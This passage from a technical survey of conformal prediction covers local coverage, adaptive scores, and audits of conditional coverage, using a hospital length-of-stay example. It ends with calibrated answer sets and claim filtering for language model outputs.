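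These guarantees hold on average over calibration sets. Hore and Barber also bound coverage for a single calibration set, but the bound is loose. Even if every neighbourhood is expected to contain 10,000 calibration examples, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence only that miscoverage is at most 25 percentage points above α.

### The effect of dimension

Let B be a ball of radius r in d dimensions and suppose that inputs are evenly spread within it. The share of the ball within 2h of its surface is

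1 − (1 − 2h/r)ᵈ.

In the table, 2h/r = 0.1 and α = 0.1. The last column gives the number of calibration examples the ball must contain for a neighbourhood of radius h inside it to contain nine on average. Nine is the minimum for a finite threshold at this α.

| Dimension d | Most coverage that can be lost | Guaranteed coverage | Calibration examples needed in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 180 |
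| 2 | 19% | 71% | 3,600 |
| 5 | 41% | 49% | 29 million |
| 10 | 65% | 25% | 9 × 10¹³ |
| 50 | 99.5% | none | 10⁶⁶ |

In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so almost every neighbourhood extends outside the ball. A smaller bandwidth h improves the bound but leaves fewer neighbours. Limiting the loss to 5 percentage points in ten dimensions would require an h of about 0.26% of the ball's radius, which would leave very few. This fits the earlier result that coverage in all large balls can be almost as hard to achieve as coverage in all large groups when the VC dimension is high.

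The bound describes the worst case, in which the method misses everyone near the boundary. The general version also depends on where the inputs fall, so inputs with many coordinates that vary mainly in a few directions could behave like inputs of much lower dimension.

### Simulations and abalone data

Hore and Barber compared the three local methods at a target coverage of 90%, using versions that randomise to avoid covering too often. Their one-dimensional simulations used 2,000 calibration examples and a Gaussian kernel with bandwidths from 0.1 to 1.6, and they repeated each experiment 50 times. Guan's method and the random-centre method both had 90% marginal coverage at every bandwidth, while the simple method's coverage was sometimes above the target and sometimes below. All three methods adapted the width of their intervals to the local spread of the answers when the bandwidth was small,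 but the widths were nearly constant when it was large.

They then increased the dimension to 50 and measured coverage inside and outside a ball that contained half of the inputs. With the bandwidth fixed at 1.5, the random-centre method had nearly equal coverage in the two halves, except in the lowest dimensions, whereas Guan's method had very uneven coverage. However, we can learn little from this comparison about high dimensions. In 50 dimensions, the new example's own weight in the random-centre method would typically exceed the total weight of all 2,000 calibration examples. The method is then close to the coin toss between all possible answers and the empty set, and that coin toss has equal coverage everywhere.

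In a second, fairer comparison, Hore and Barber let the bandwidth grow with the dimension so that each threshold depended on the equivalent of about 50 examples. Except in the lowest dimensions, coverage in the two halves was then about 1 percentage point from the target for the random-centre method and about 3 points for Guan's. The simple method covered well over 90% in both halves. Because half of all inputs is a very large group, even these results give little information about coverage close to a particular input.

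The third test used data on 4,177 abalones, a third of them for calibration, to predict age from sex and four measurements. The kernel gave weight only to abalones of the same sex (male, female or infant) whose measurements all differed by at most h. The random-centre method had nearly equal coverage for the three sexes, while the coverage of Guan's method varied widely between them for some prediction models. The random-centre result is expected in theory, because the random centre always has the same sex as the new abalone, so coverage given the centre implies coverage given the sex.

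At the smallest bandwidth, 0.05, the random-centre method's coverage stayed close to 90% across the range of lengths, while coverage for Guan's method was well above the target at some lengths and well below it at others. The random-centre method's intervals were also slightly narrower than Guan's at most bandwidths.

### Different sets for identical inputs

Because the centre is random, two patients with identical records can receive different intervals, and so can one patient if the hospital runs the method twice. Hore and Barber measured how much the interval's width changed between draws with the data and the input fixed. At small bandwidths, the width typically differed from its median by about 10% in the one-dimensional simulations and by 10–20% for the abalone data. The hospital must use the first draw, since choosing the narrowest of several intervals would invalidate the guarantee.

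Hore and Barber concede that this may be a substantial limitation in practice. They reply that the local guarantees depend on the random centre, but they also tried to remove the randomness by averaging. For each candidate answer, the method can add up the weights of the new example and of all calibration examples that score at least as high as the candidate, and include the candidate if the total is above α. The averaged version computes this total for many random centres and compares the mean with α.

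Averaging over enough draws gives identical inputs practically identical sets. But it lowers the guaranteed coverage from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, or from 90% to 80% in the example. In simulations, the averaged method covered far more than 90%. It behaves much like the simple local method with a different kernel, so it has similar problems with marginal coverage. Hore and Barber leave open whether there is a better way to combine the draws.

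Fixed bins avoid the problem because, if the kernel spreads its weight evenly over the new patient's age band, every possible centre gives the same threshold. The method then amounts to calibrating each age band separately. Identical patients get identical intervals, but two patients whose ages fall just on either side of a band's edge may get very different ones.

### Nearest neighbours under a smoothness assumption

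If a hospital is willing to assume that answers change smoothly with the input, it can use a deterministic method to get approximate coverage at the input itself. In *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics*, Bugni, Canay and Kim (2026) study a version that uses the k calibration examples nearest to x. It scores each example's answer as if it belonged to the new patient, for example by its distance from f(x), and computes the threshold from these k scores as split conformal prediction does.

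They assume that the density of inputs is positive at x and does not change abruptly nearby, and that the distribution of answers varies smoothly around x in a precise sense (differentiability in quadratic mean). Coverage at x is then at least

1 − α − constant × (k/n)^(1/d).

Let r be the distance to the (k + 1)-th nearest example. Given r, the answers of the k nearest examples are independent draws from the distribution of answers among patients within distance r of x. If the new answer came from the same distribution, the ranking argument would give coverage of at least 1 − α. But it comes from the distribution at x, so coverage can fall below 1 − α by at most the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. Under the smoothness assumption, this difference is at most a constant times r, which is typically of order (k/n)^(1/d).

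The result also holds at the edge of the input range, such as for the youngest patients a hospital admits. It does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the smoothness assumption rules out changing the answers at x alone. Hore and Barber prove a similar result for the random-centre method, whose coverage at a single input approaches 1 − α as the bandwidth shrinks, provided the number of neighbours keeps growing.

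The constant depends on how quickly the answers change near x, which the hospital would have to know or assume. High dimension is also a problem. With 100,000 calibration examples and k = 19 neighbours, the fewest that give a finite threshold at α = 0.05, (k/n)^(1/d) is 0.0002 in one dimension, 0.42 in ten and 0.84 in fifty. For a fixed k, halving this value takes twice as much data in one dimension and about a thousand times as much in ten. A local method for long records or prompts would therefore need to summarise the input in only a few dimensions, and its guarantee would apply to neighbourhoods in that summary.

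## Scores that adapt to the input, and tests of conditional coverage

Methods for groups and neighbourhoods use different thresholds for different inputs. Another approach keeps one threshold and changes the score. When the score was the absolute error, a single threshold gave far lower coverage for patients whose outcomes were hard to predict than for those whose outcomes were easy to predict. A score that accounts for the uncertainty of each prediction can bring coverage much closer to 90% at every input.

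### Dividing by the expected error

The simplest adaptive score uses a second model, σ̂(x), which predicts the typical size of the first model's errors at x. The score is the scaled residual

s(x, y) = |y − f(x)| / σ̂(x),

and the prediction set is f(x) ± qσ̂(x).

In the hospital example, suppose σ̂ correctly gives 1 day for easy patients and 3 days for hard ones. A 3-day error for a hard patient then gets the same score as a 1-day error for an easy patient. Scores have the same distribution in both groups, and with plenty of data the threshold q approaches 1.64. Easy patients get intervals of ±1.64 days, hard patients get ±4.93 days, and coverage is 90% in both groups. Calibrating each group separately would give the same intervals, but would require the hospital to specify the groups.

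Only the relative sizes of the predicted errors matter. If σ̂ is twice as large as it should be for every patient, q halves and the intervals stay the same. But if σ̂ is 2 days instead of 3 for hard patients, q is 1.73, and coverage is 92% for easy patients and 75% for hard ones. Hard patients still get far better coverage than the 48% they get when the score is the absolute error.

### Estimating quantiles or the whole distribution

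Conformalized quantile regression, introduced in 2019, drops the central prediction. It trains one model l(x) for the α/2 quantile of the answer and another, u(x), for the 1 − α/2 quantile. With α = 0.1, these are the 5% and 95% quantiles. The score is

s(x, y) = max{l(x) − y, y − u(x)}.

The score is negative if y lies between the two estimated quantiles, l(x) and u(x), and positive if y lies outside them. Its size is the distance from y to the nearer quantile. The prediction set is the interval from l(x) − q to u(x) + q, so calibration widens the band if it covers too little and narrows it if it covers too much. If both quantile models are correct, exactly 10% of scores are positive at every input, and q approaches zero.

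The correction adds the same number of days for every patient, which can leave coverage uneven. Suppose the quantile models produce bands half as wide as they should be, ±0.82 days for easy patients and ±2.47 for hard ones. Calibration adds about 0.92 days to each side, which brings coverage to 92% for easy patients and 74% for hard ones. Scaled residuals would correct the same proportional error completely.

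Distributional conformal prediction, from 2021, estimates a whole distribution at each input. Start with a base score v(x, y), such as the absolute error, and let F̂(t | x) be the estimated probability that the base score at x is at most t. The new score is

s(x, y) = F̂(v(x, y) | x).

If the estimate is correct, an error of 2 days gets a score of 0.95 for an easy patient, because 95% of easy patients have smaller errors. The same error gets a score of 0.50 for a hard patient. When the base score is continuous, the new score is uniform between 0 and 1 at every input, so the threshold settles at 0.9 and coverage is 90% everywhere.

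### Adaptive prediction sets for labels

Adaptive prediction sets apply a similar idea to classification. Rank the labels from most to least probable according to the classifier, and write p̂(y | x) for the probability it gives label y. The score is

s(x, y) = (total probability of the labels ranked above y) + U p̂(y | x),

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, this score is also uniform at every input. Label y is the true answer with probability p̂(y | x), and its score then falls uniformly in a segment of exactly that length.

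Suppose four in five multiple-choice questions are easy, with options A to D having a 95%, 3%, 1% and 1% chance of being correct. For the remaining hard questions, the chances are 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%. The simpler score, one minus the label's probability, gives sets containing every option with a probability of at least 30%. These sets cover the correct answer for 95% of easy questions and 75% of hard ones, even though the classifier's probabilities are perfect. Adaptive prediction sets contain A, B and C for hard questions. For easy questions, they contain only A about 95% of the time and are empty otherwise. Coverage is 90% for both kinds of question.

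Many users would object to the occasional empty set. Setting U to 1, so that each label's whole probability counts, avoids this here. The threshold then rises to 0.95, and the sets are {A} and {A, B, C}, with coverage of 95% and 90% respectively. This version is deterministic, but its coverage can no longer be exactly the same at every input.

### What the model must get right

All four scores are fitted without the calibration data, so they keep the marginal guarantee no matter how poor their models are, but their conditional coverage depends on how good the models are.

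Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, bound the gap between coverage at an input and 1 − α by constants times three errors:

- the score-estimation error, which is the difference between the trained score and the ideal score it would approach with unlimited data;
- the calibration error, which comes from computing the threshold from finitely many examples;
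- the mismatch error, which is the difference between the threshold in use and the one that this input needs, even with the ideal score and unlimited calibration data.

The absolute error gives hard patients a threshold of 1.93 days when they need 4.93, and this mismatch never goes away. Correctly scaled residuals remove it, because every patient then needs the same threshold.

It is also zero for conformalized quantile regression and distributional conformal prediction. Their total error is therefore of order

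δ + 1/√n,

where δ is the score-estimation error and n is the number of calibration examples. This rate omits constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes independent examples, bounded scores, and a trained score that approaches its ideal version at every input and answer. The score distribution must also be reasonably smooth, with no gaps in its range.

With 10,000 calibration examples, 1/√n is 0.01, so δ is likely to matter more, and the rate does not show how quickly δ shrinks. Learning the quantiles at every input requires either a correct model of how they depend on the input or an assumption that they change smoothly. These methods avoid the impossibility theorem by making such assumptions. Unlike the rate for local weights, this rate does not include the input's dimension, but learning quantiles from smoothness alone is also much harder in high dimensions. An adaptive score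 avoids this difficulty only if its model captures simpler structure in the data.

Simulations by Min and colleagues show how much conditional coverage depends on the model. They used ten input variables, 1,000 training examples and 500 calibration examples, and varied how the noise depended on the inputs. Their adaptive scores subtracted an estimate of the 90% quantile of the absolute error at each input. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between coverage at an input and the 90% target when the test and calibration inputs had the same distribution.

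| Noise pattern | Absolute error | Linear quantile model | Quantile forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.4 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| Second | 6.2 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Third | 3.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The two flexible models barely narrowed the gap for the first pattern, reduced it by over a third for the second, and at least halved it for the third. The linear model could not represent any of these patterns and made almost no difference. All the methods had marginal coverage close to 90%.

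### Why shorter intervals can be worse

Average set size is a poor guide to conditional coverage. *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani, 2024) gives an example with two noise levels in which the shortest sets with 90% marginal coverage differ from the sets with 90% coverage at every input. For the shortest sets, the density of the score at the threshold is the same at both noise levels. Otherwise, one could shorten the intervals where the density is low, lengthen them slightly where it is high, and keep the same overall coverage with a smaller average length.

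For the hospital, this rule gives intervals of about ±1.78 days for easy patients and ±2.96 for hard ones:

| Intervals | Average half-width (days) | Easy patients covered | Hard patients covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 1.90 | 92% | 68% |
| Same width for everyone | 1.93 | 95% | 48% |
| 90% in each group | 1.97 | 90% | 90% |

If a hospital chose the method with the shortest intervals, those intervals would miss the true value for nearly a third of hard patients. *Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction* (2025) recommends considering set size and conditional coverage together, because a method whose model has learned little can still achieve good conditional coverage by producing very large sets.

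### Measuring coverage in a group

The most direct check is to count how often the prediction sets cover the true outcome in each group, using test examples that were not used in training or calibration. If a group has m test examples and true coverage c, the standard error of the estimated coverage is √(c(1 − c)/m). The table applies this formula to a true coverage of 90%. Its last column gives the true coverage that a one-sided test at the 5% level would flag as too low about 80% of the time.

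| Test examples in the group | Standard error | Range of 95% of estimates | Coverage that the test usually detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | 82% to 98% | 78% or less |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 87.4% to 92.6% | 86.5% or less |
| 5,000 | 0.4 points | 89.2% to 90.8% | 88.9% or less |

Fifty examples are enough to show that hard patients have 48% coverage, but too few to reliably distinguish 85% from 90%. These counts are per group, so a hospital that wants 500 test examples from a group that makes up 1% of admissions needs about 50,000 test patients.

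A group can have good coverage on average even when coverage is poor in parts of it. Boruah (2026), in *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction*, split each of five datasets into quarters by predicted value and calibrated each quarter separately. Average coverage in every quarter was between 89.6% and 92.6%. When Boruah divided each quarter in two, coverage was clearly uneven on the three larger datasets. On one of these, a superconductor dataset, coverage in the worst eighth fell short by 8.5 percentage points more than chance would explain.

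### Searching for the worst group

Auditors often look for the group with the lowest coverage. The more groups they examine, the lower the worst estimate tends to be, even if every group has the intended coverage. If every group has 90% true coverage and 50 test examples, a given group has a 2.5% chance of having an estimated coverage of 80% or less. With 20 separate groups, the chance that at least one does is 39%, and with 100 groups it is 92%.

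One remedy is to require stronger evidence before reporting a group. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 100 groups below 5%, the auditor would report only groups with estimated coverage of 72% or less, but would miss many real failures. Boruah instead uses the actual group sizes to simulate the worst estimate a method would produce if its coverage were the same in every group, then subtracts the shortfall expected in that case from the observed shortfall.

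This correction matters most for small datasets. Boruah's smallest dataset had 88 test examples, or about 22 per quarter. Separate calibration appeared to fall short by 9.4 points in the worst quarter, but 6.1 of those points would be expected from chance. For split conformal prediction with the absolute error, chance accounted for 6.5 points of a 17.7-point shortfall. On the two largest datasets, which had more than 4,000 test examples each, chance accounted for only about one point.

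*Worst-slab coverage* extends the search to groups that nobody specified in advance. For a direction v and two numbers a and b, a slab is the set of inputs with a ≤ vᵀx ≤ b. If v picks out age, a slab is an age range; other directions combine several variables. The method tries many random directions and reports the lowest coverage it finds in any slab that contains at least a fraction δ (often 10%) of the test examples.

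With so many slabs to choose from, the search nearly always finds one that has low coverage by chance. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, tested the measure on simulated data with eight input variables, only one of which affected the noise. With 1,500 test examples, worst-slab coverage was 74% for ordinary conformal intervals and 79% for intervals that had exactly 90% coverage at every input. The measure therefore wrongly indicated a serious failure in the second set of intervals.

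The remedy is to search for the worst slab on one half of the test data and measure its coverage on the other, as *TabReliBench* (2026) does when evaluating models for tabular data. The search does not use the second half, so the coverage estimate is not biased downwards. But each step uses only half the data, and the slab with the lowest coverage in the first half may not have the lowest true coverage.

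### Training a model to predict misses

A more flexible audit is to train a second model to predict which test examples will have labels outside their prediction sets. If coverage is 90% at every input, no model can do better than always predicting a 90% chance of coverage. If the second model does better on new data, that is evidence that coverage varies across inputs.

Braun and colleagues turn this improvement into a measure of the gap. Let I be 1 if the set covers and 0 if it misses, let c(x) be the true coverage at x, and let h(x) be the second model's prediction of it. The expected improvement in squared error over the constant 0.9 is

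E[(I − 0.9)²] − E[(I − h(X))²] = E[(c(X) − 0.9)²] − E[(c(X) − h(X))²].

The first term on the right is the average squared coverage gap, and the other is the second model's error. The improvement therefore cannot exceed the gap, and equals it only if the second model has no error.

They recommend a version that measures the average absolute gap, because the second model needs to predict only whether coverage at x is too high or too low. This version averages over all test examples, using I − 0.9 where h(x) is above 0.9 and 0.9 − I where it is below. In the hospital example with the absolute error, if the second model learned to tell easy patients from hard ones, the result would be 0.9 × 4.7 + 0.1 × 42, or about 8.4 percentage points.

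Braun and colleagues use cross-validation so that the second model never predicts examples it was trained on. In the eight-variable simulation, their estimate for the ordinary intervals was 9.1 points, close to the true value of 9.8. For the ideal intervals it was −0.5 points, within sampling error of zero. A common method, which divides the inputs into clusters and averages the gap over them, gave 1.6 points for the ordinary intervals and 1.4 for the ideal ones, so it failed to distinguish the two.

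The result is a lower bound apart from sampling error, so a weak second model makes coverage look more even than it is. Braun and colleagues compared models on eight real datasets, expressing each model's estimate as a percentage of the largest estimate from any model. The average was 73% for a pretrained model for tabular data, 69% for a fast boosted-tree model and 34% for clustering.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, use the second model's predictions more directly. Their method has four steps:

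1. Fit and calibrate the conformal method on half of the data.
2. Compute prediction sets for the other half and record which ones cover.
3. Train a classifier to predict coverage from the input, and adjust its probabilities to match observed frequencies.
4. Average |h(x) − (1 − α)| over the second half, and repeat the whole procedure with several random splits.

They call the result the Conditional Validity Index and divide it into undercoverage and overcoverage. If overall coverage is exactly 90%, the two parts must be equal, because the gaps average to zero. Both are 4.2 points in the hospital example. Reporting how many patients fall below the target and by how much is more informative. Here a tenth of patients are 42 points below the target, while the rest are about 5 points above it.

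The index approaches the true average gap as the data grow if the classifier's predictions converge to the true coverage at every input and coverage itself stabilizes. With limited data, the index can be too high or too low. If coverage were perfect but the classifier's predictions were off by 5 points in random directions, the index would be 5 points. Braun and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it compares the predictions with actual misses.

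Zhou and colleagues tested whether the index could rank nine methods for constructing intervals, using 2,000 simulated examples. Across four settings, the average rank correlation with the true order was between 0.70 and 0.80. They also used the classifier to flag new inputs where coverage is probably low. A hospital could have a doctor review the patients it flags, although no theorem guarantees the estimate for any one patient.

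A hospital that uses an audit to choose a score should calibrate the chosen method on fresh data. Zhou and colleagues refit the method on the full dataset, including the data used to choose it, so the usual proof of marginal coverage does not apply. Min and colleagues propose a selection rule that treats the test example and the calibration examples alike. This preserves the guarantee, but the exact form of the rule requires repeating the selection for every candidate answer.

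### Results on real data

Braun and colleagues compared 13 conformal methods on six public datasets where the value to predict is a single number. They used 60% of each dataset for training, 10% for calibration and 30% for testing, set a coverage target of 90%, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows three of the methods. The gap is the estimated average distance from 90% coverage, in percentage points. Lengths can be compared only within a row.

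| Dataset | Gap: absolute error | Gap: scaled residual | Gap: quantile regression | Length: absolute error | Length: scaled residual | Length: quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ailerons | 4.6 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.39 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| bank8FM | 9.8 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| cpu_act | 9.6 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| house_8L | 5.8 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.64 |
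| miami | 8.4 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| sulfur | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 1.49 | 1.43 | 1.36 |

Scaled residuals reduced the average gap from 7.2 to 2.8 points, and conformalized quantile regression reduced it to 5.4 points. Scaled residuals had the smallest gap of all 13 methods on three datasets, and their intervals were longer than those from the absolute error on only one dataset, bank8FM.

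Boruah's results favour quantile regression instead. On a dataset of about 20,000 California house prices, coverage from the lowest to the highest quarter of predicted prices was as follows:

| Score | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 98% | 95% | 88% | 79% |
| Scaled residual | 95% | 91% | 88% | 86% |
| Quantile regression | 90% | 90% | 91% | 90% |

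Boruah compared coverage across quarters of the predicted value on five datasets. Scaled residuals had significantly uneven coverage in most random splits on three of the datasets, and quantile regression did on only one. The two studies used different data and models. Boruah looked for unevenness along the predicted value and one important input variable, while Braun and colleagues looked for any pattern that their second model could learn. Both found that the absolute error did poorly, but neither ranking of the adaptive scores is likely to hold for every dataset.

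For classification, Braun and colleagues compared the simple score with a version of adaptive prediction sets that had no random term. The adaptive version had the larger average gap on all four image collections, including CIFAR-100, where the gap was 4.1 points against 0.7 for the simple score. On a measure that penalises very low coverage more heavily, the simple score did worse on CIFAR-100, which they attribute to its larger number of empty sets. Adaptive sets equalise coverage when the probabilities are correct and the random term is included, but this experiment omitted the random term and could not guarantee that the probabilities were correct.

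### Why no test can certify every input

An audit's test set may contain no cases from a small region. If the intervals always fail for a condition that affects one patient in 10,000, a test set of 5,000 patients has a 61% chance of containing no one with that condition. The hospital would need about 30,000 test patients for a 95% chance of including at least one, and a single failed interval would be only weak evidence that the intervals fail for that condition in general.

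A larger test set would not remove the basic difficulty. In two hypothetical hospitals, no two patients have the same record. In the first, every patient's interval has a 90% chance of containing the length of stay. In the second, each possible record leads to exactly one length of stay, and the intervals contain it for all but a randomly scattered 10% of records. Coverage in the second hospital is therefore either 0% or 100% at each input, and differs from 90% by an average of 18 percentage points.

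Test data from the two hospitals look the same, because in each the patients have distinct records and a random 90% or so of them are covered. Any audit therefore approves both hospitals equally often, however large the audit and however good its second model. The auditor can rule out the second hospital only by assuming that similar patients have similar coverage, or that misses follow a pattern that a model could learn. A successful audit supports a claim about the groups and patterns it had enough data to examine, in the population that supplied the test data.

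## Conformal methods for language model outputs

The methods described so far build a prediction set by comparing each possible answer's score with a threshold. This works for numbers and short lists of labels, but a language model can write too many different texts to check them all. Free text also has no single true answer for the set to cover, since "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" all answer the same question correctly.

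One can list the possible next tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds its text, but prediction sets of tokens are of little use. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Kotla and Kotla, 2025) applied adaptive prediction sets to Gemma-2B, a small model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. At a 90% coverage target, the average set contained 847 tokens. Covering each token 90% of the time also doesn't guarantee 90% coverage of a whole answer. If each set in a 20-token answer missed independently 10% of the time, all 20 sets would contain the correct token only 12% of the time. Each token also depends on those before it, which breaks exchangeability, as the survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) points out.

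Conformal methods for free text treat a whole prompt and its response as one example. They also need a *judge*, a fixed rule that decides whether a response, or a statement within it, is acceptable. The judge can be a person, a comparison with a reference answer, or another language model. Exchangeability applies to whole examples, so new prompts must come from the same source as the calibration prompts, and the model and its settings must not change.

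### Sets of answers

Standard conformal prediction applies to multiple-choice questions without new theory, because the method can score every option. It guarantees marginal coverage of the correct option, averaged over the calibration questions and the new question.

If the model's probabilities are not available, one can sample many responses and count them. Suppose 20 samples give A 14 times, C five times and D once. If the score is one minus the frequency, A, C and D score 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95, and a threshold of 0.8 gives the set {A, C}. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction for open-ended questions, after grouping sampled answers that have the same meaning. Its score combines the frequency with a measure of how much the question reduces the model's uncertainty at each layer.

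For longer texts, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, calibrate the sampling process itself. One of their examples is a model that writes reports on chest X-rays, where a report is acceptable if its findings match a radiologist's. The method builds a set of reports as follows:

1. Sample a new report from the model.
2. Discard it if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to a report already in the set. Otherwise, add it.
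3. Stop if the estimated confidence that the set contains an acceptable report is high enough, or if the sampling budget has run out. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The method uses three thresholds, for quality, similarity and confidence. A combination of thresholds fails on a prompt if the resulting set contains no acceptable response. To calibrate the thresholds, the method tests many combinations, each against the hypothesis that it fails on more than a fraction α of prompts. It uses only combinations for which it can reject this hypothesis on the calibration data. For example, with 500 calibration prompts, α = 0.1 and a 5% significance level, a single combination chosen in advance passes an exact binomial test if it fails on at most 38 prompts. Testing many combinations requires stronger evidence for each.

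The resulting guarantee is training-conditional. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, at least a fraction 1 − α of future prompts get a set with at least one acceptable response. Users can't tell from the guarantee which response is acceptable, and the others may all be wrong. Quach and colleagues therefore also calibrate a rule that highlights individual sentences likely to be correct.

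### When no sampled answer is acceptable

A model may not produce an acceptable answer within its sampling budget. In ordinary conformal prediction, an infinite threshold always achieves coverage because it returns every possible answer. Here it returns only the sampled answers, which may all be wrong. Quach and colleagues' method then finds no valid combination of thresholds, and the user has to give up on the task or accept a lower coverage target.

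Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, measure this limit. Suppose the model answers each of 2,000 calibration questions 20 times, and for 300 questions none of the answers is acceptable. Then no method of choosing among the sampled answers can be expected to cover much more than 85% of new questions. Li and colleagues put the lowest achievable α at F/(n + 1), where F is the number of such failures and n is the number of calibration questions. Their calibration rule requires α to be at least (F + 1)/(n + 1), because it treats the unseen test question as a possible failure. The difference is negligible with 2,000 questions, but with 20 questions and three failures the two values are 14% and 19%.

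Wang and colleagues keep the 300 questions that the model cannot answer and give them an infinite score. If they dropped these questions and calibrated on the rest, coverage would be about 90% on questions the model can answer and zero on the others, or 76.5% overall.

Li and colleagues tested their method on six question-answering datasets, including medical and financial ones, with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 4,000 questions from each dataset, half of them for calibration, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. Coverage met the target whenever α was above the limit and usually fell short when α was below it. The 20 samples often contained an acceptable answer even when the model's most likely answer was wrong.

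Sampling more answers lowered the limit, but with diminishing returns. This is expected, because the remaining failures are on questions the model rarely gets right. If each sample has a 1% chance of being acceptable, 20 samples include an acceptable one 18% of the time, and 100 samples do so only 63% of the time.

### Removing doubtful claims

Most users want one response rather than a set of 20. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) makes a single response safer by removing doubtful claims, a procedure called claim filtering.

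They connect this to prediction sets through *entailment*, the relation between a statement and whatever follows from it. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" follows from many statements that are more specific, such as "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". The vaguer statement can stand for the set of all statements that entail it, and it is correct exactly when that set contains the truth. Removing claims from a response makes it less specific and so enlarges the set, much as a higher threshold widens an interval.

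The method uses a language model to split each response into claims. It gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1, for instance by asking a model or by counting the alternative responses that support the claim. For calibration, the judge labels every claim as true or false. A response's score is the highest confidence among its false claims, or zero if it has none. The threshold q is the k-th smallest score, with k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as usual, and the method keeps only claims with confidence above q.

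Suppose there are five calibration responses with three claims each:

| Response | Confidence in true claims | Confidence in false claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0.92, 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.97, 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.55, 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.93, 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

With α = 0.2, k is ⌈0.8 × 6⌉ = 5, so q is the largest score, 0.82. If a new response has claims with confidences of 0.96, 0.84 and 0.50, the filter keeps the first two. By the usual ranking argument, a new response's score is at most q with probability at least 5/6, or 83%. When it is, all its false claims have confidences of at most q, so the filter removes them.

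With α = 0.4, k is 4 and q falls to 0.70, so the method keeps more claims but guarantees only 4/6, or 67%. With α = 0.1, k is 6, which exceeds the number of calibration responses, so the method removes every claim.

The guarantee is on the probability that all the remaining claims are correct, averaged over the calibration responses, the new prompt and the new response. Requiring every claim in a response to be correct is much stricter than requiring 90% of claims to be true. If a response has ten claims, each independently true with probability 98%, all ten are true only 82% of the time.

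The threshold also depends on the false claims with the highest confidence. At α = 0.2, the false claim in response 5 raises q from 0.70 to 0.82. Across the five responses, the filter then removes three of the ten true claims along with all five false ones.

Ties need care because models asked for a confidence tend to repeat a few round numbers. The rule in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) keeps claims exactly at the threshold, which would leave the false claim in response 5 of the example. The example instead removes claims at the threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto break ties by adding a little random noise to the confidences.

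Their experiments used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Filtering raised the share of fully correct responses from 30% to 80% for short biographies, from 78% to 93% for factual questions, and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems, while keeping most of the claims. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Claims that depend on one another

Judging claims separately works well for a biography, where a person's birthplace and profession are largely unrelated, but *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) argues that it works less well for reasoning. In the standard proof that √2 is irrational, for example, "p² is even" follows from "p² = 2q²". If the filter removes "p² = 2q²", the claim that p² is even has no justification.

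*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore represents a response as a graph that links each claim to the claims it relies on. The filter keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim depends on. The guarantee then covers the event that all remaining claims are correct and properly supported, with the probability averaged over the same quantities as before. The method requires the dependencies between claims, which in practice it estimates.

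In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to solve 202 competition mathematics problems and measured how many claims remained after filtering. The solutions averaged 7.3 claims each. About 81% of the solutions were entirely correct, so an 80% target needs practically no filtering. At a 97% target, the graph-based method with its original confidence measure kept only 0.73 claims per problem, or 10%.

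Hittesdorf and colleagues raised this to 1.76 claims, or 24%, by training a model to assign confidences that retain more true claims. Coverage was within half a percentage point of the target. At coverage targets between 92% and 95%, their method met the target and kept 60–105% more claims than the original.

The original measure removed so much because it counts only how often a claim reappears when the model solves the problem again. One solution used Vieta's formulas, a valid but less common approach, so important steps never reappeared. At a 94% target, the original method removed all 12 of the solution's claims, although every one was correct. The trained version kept nine because it also used each claim's position in the argument and its links to other claims.

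At targets of 98% and 99%, even the trained version removed everything. Hittesdorf and colleagues attribute this to too few problems with errors in the calibration set. A better model alone would not solve this, since a 99% target needs at least 99 labelled responses, and the threshold then depends on the worst few of them.

### Certifying the first steps of an argument

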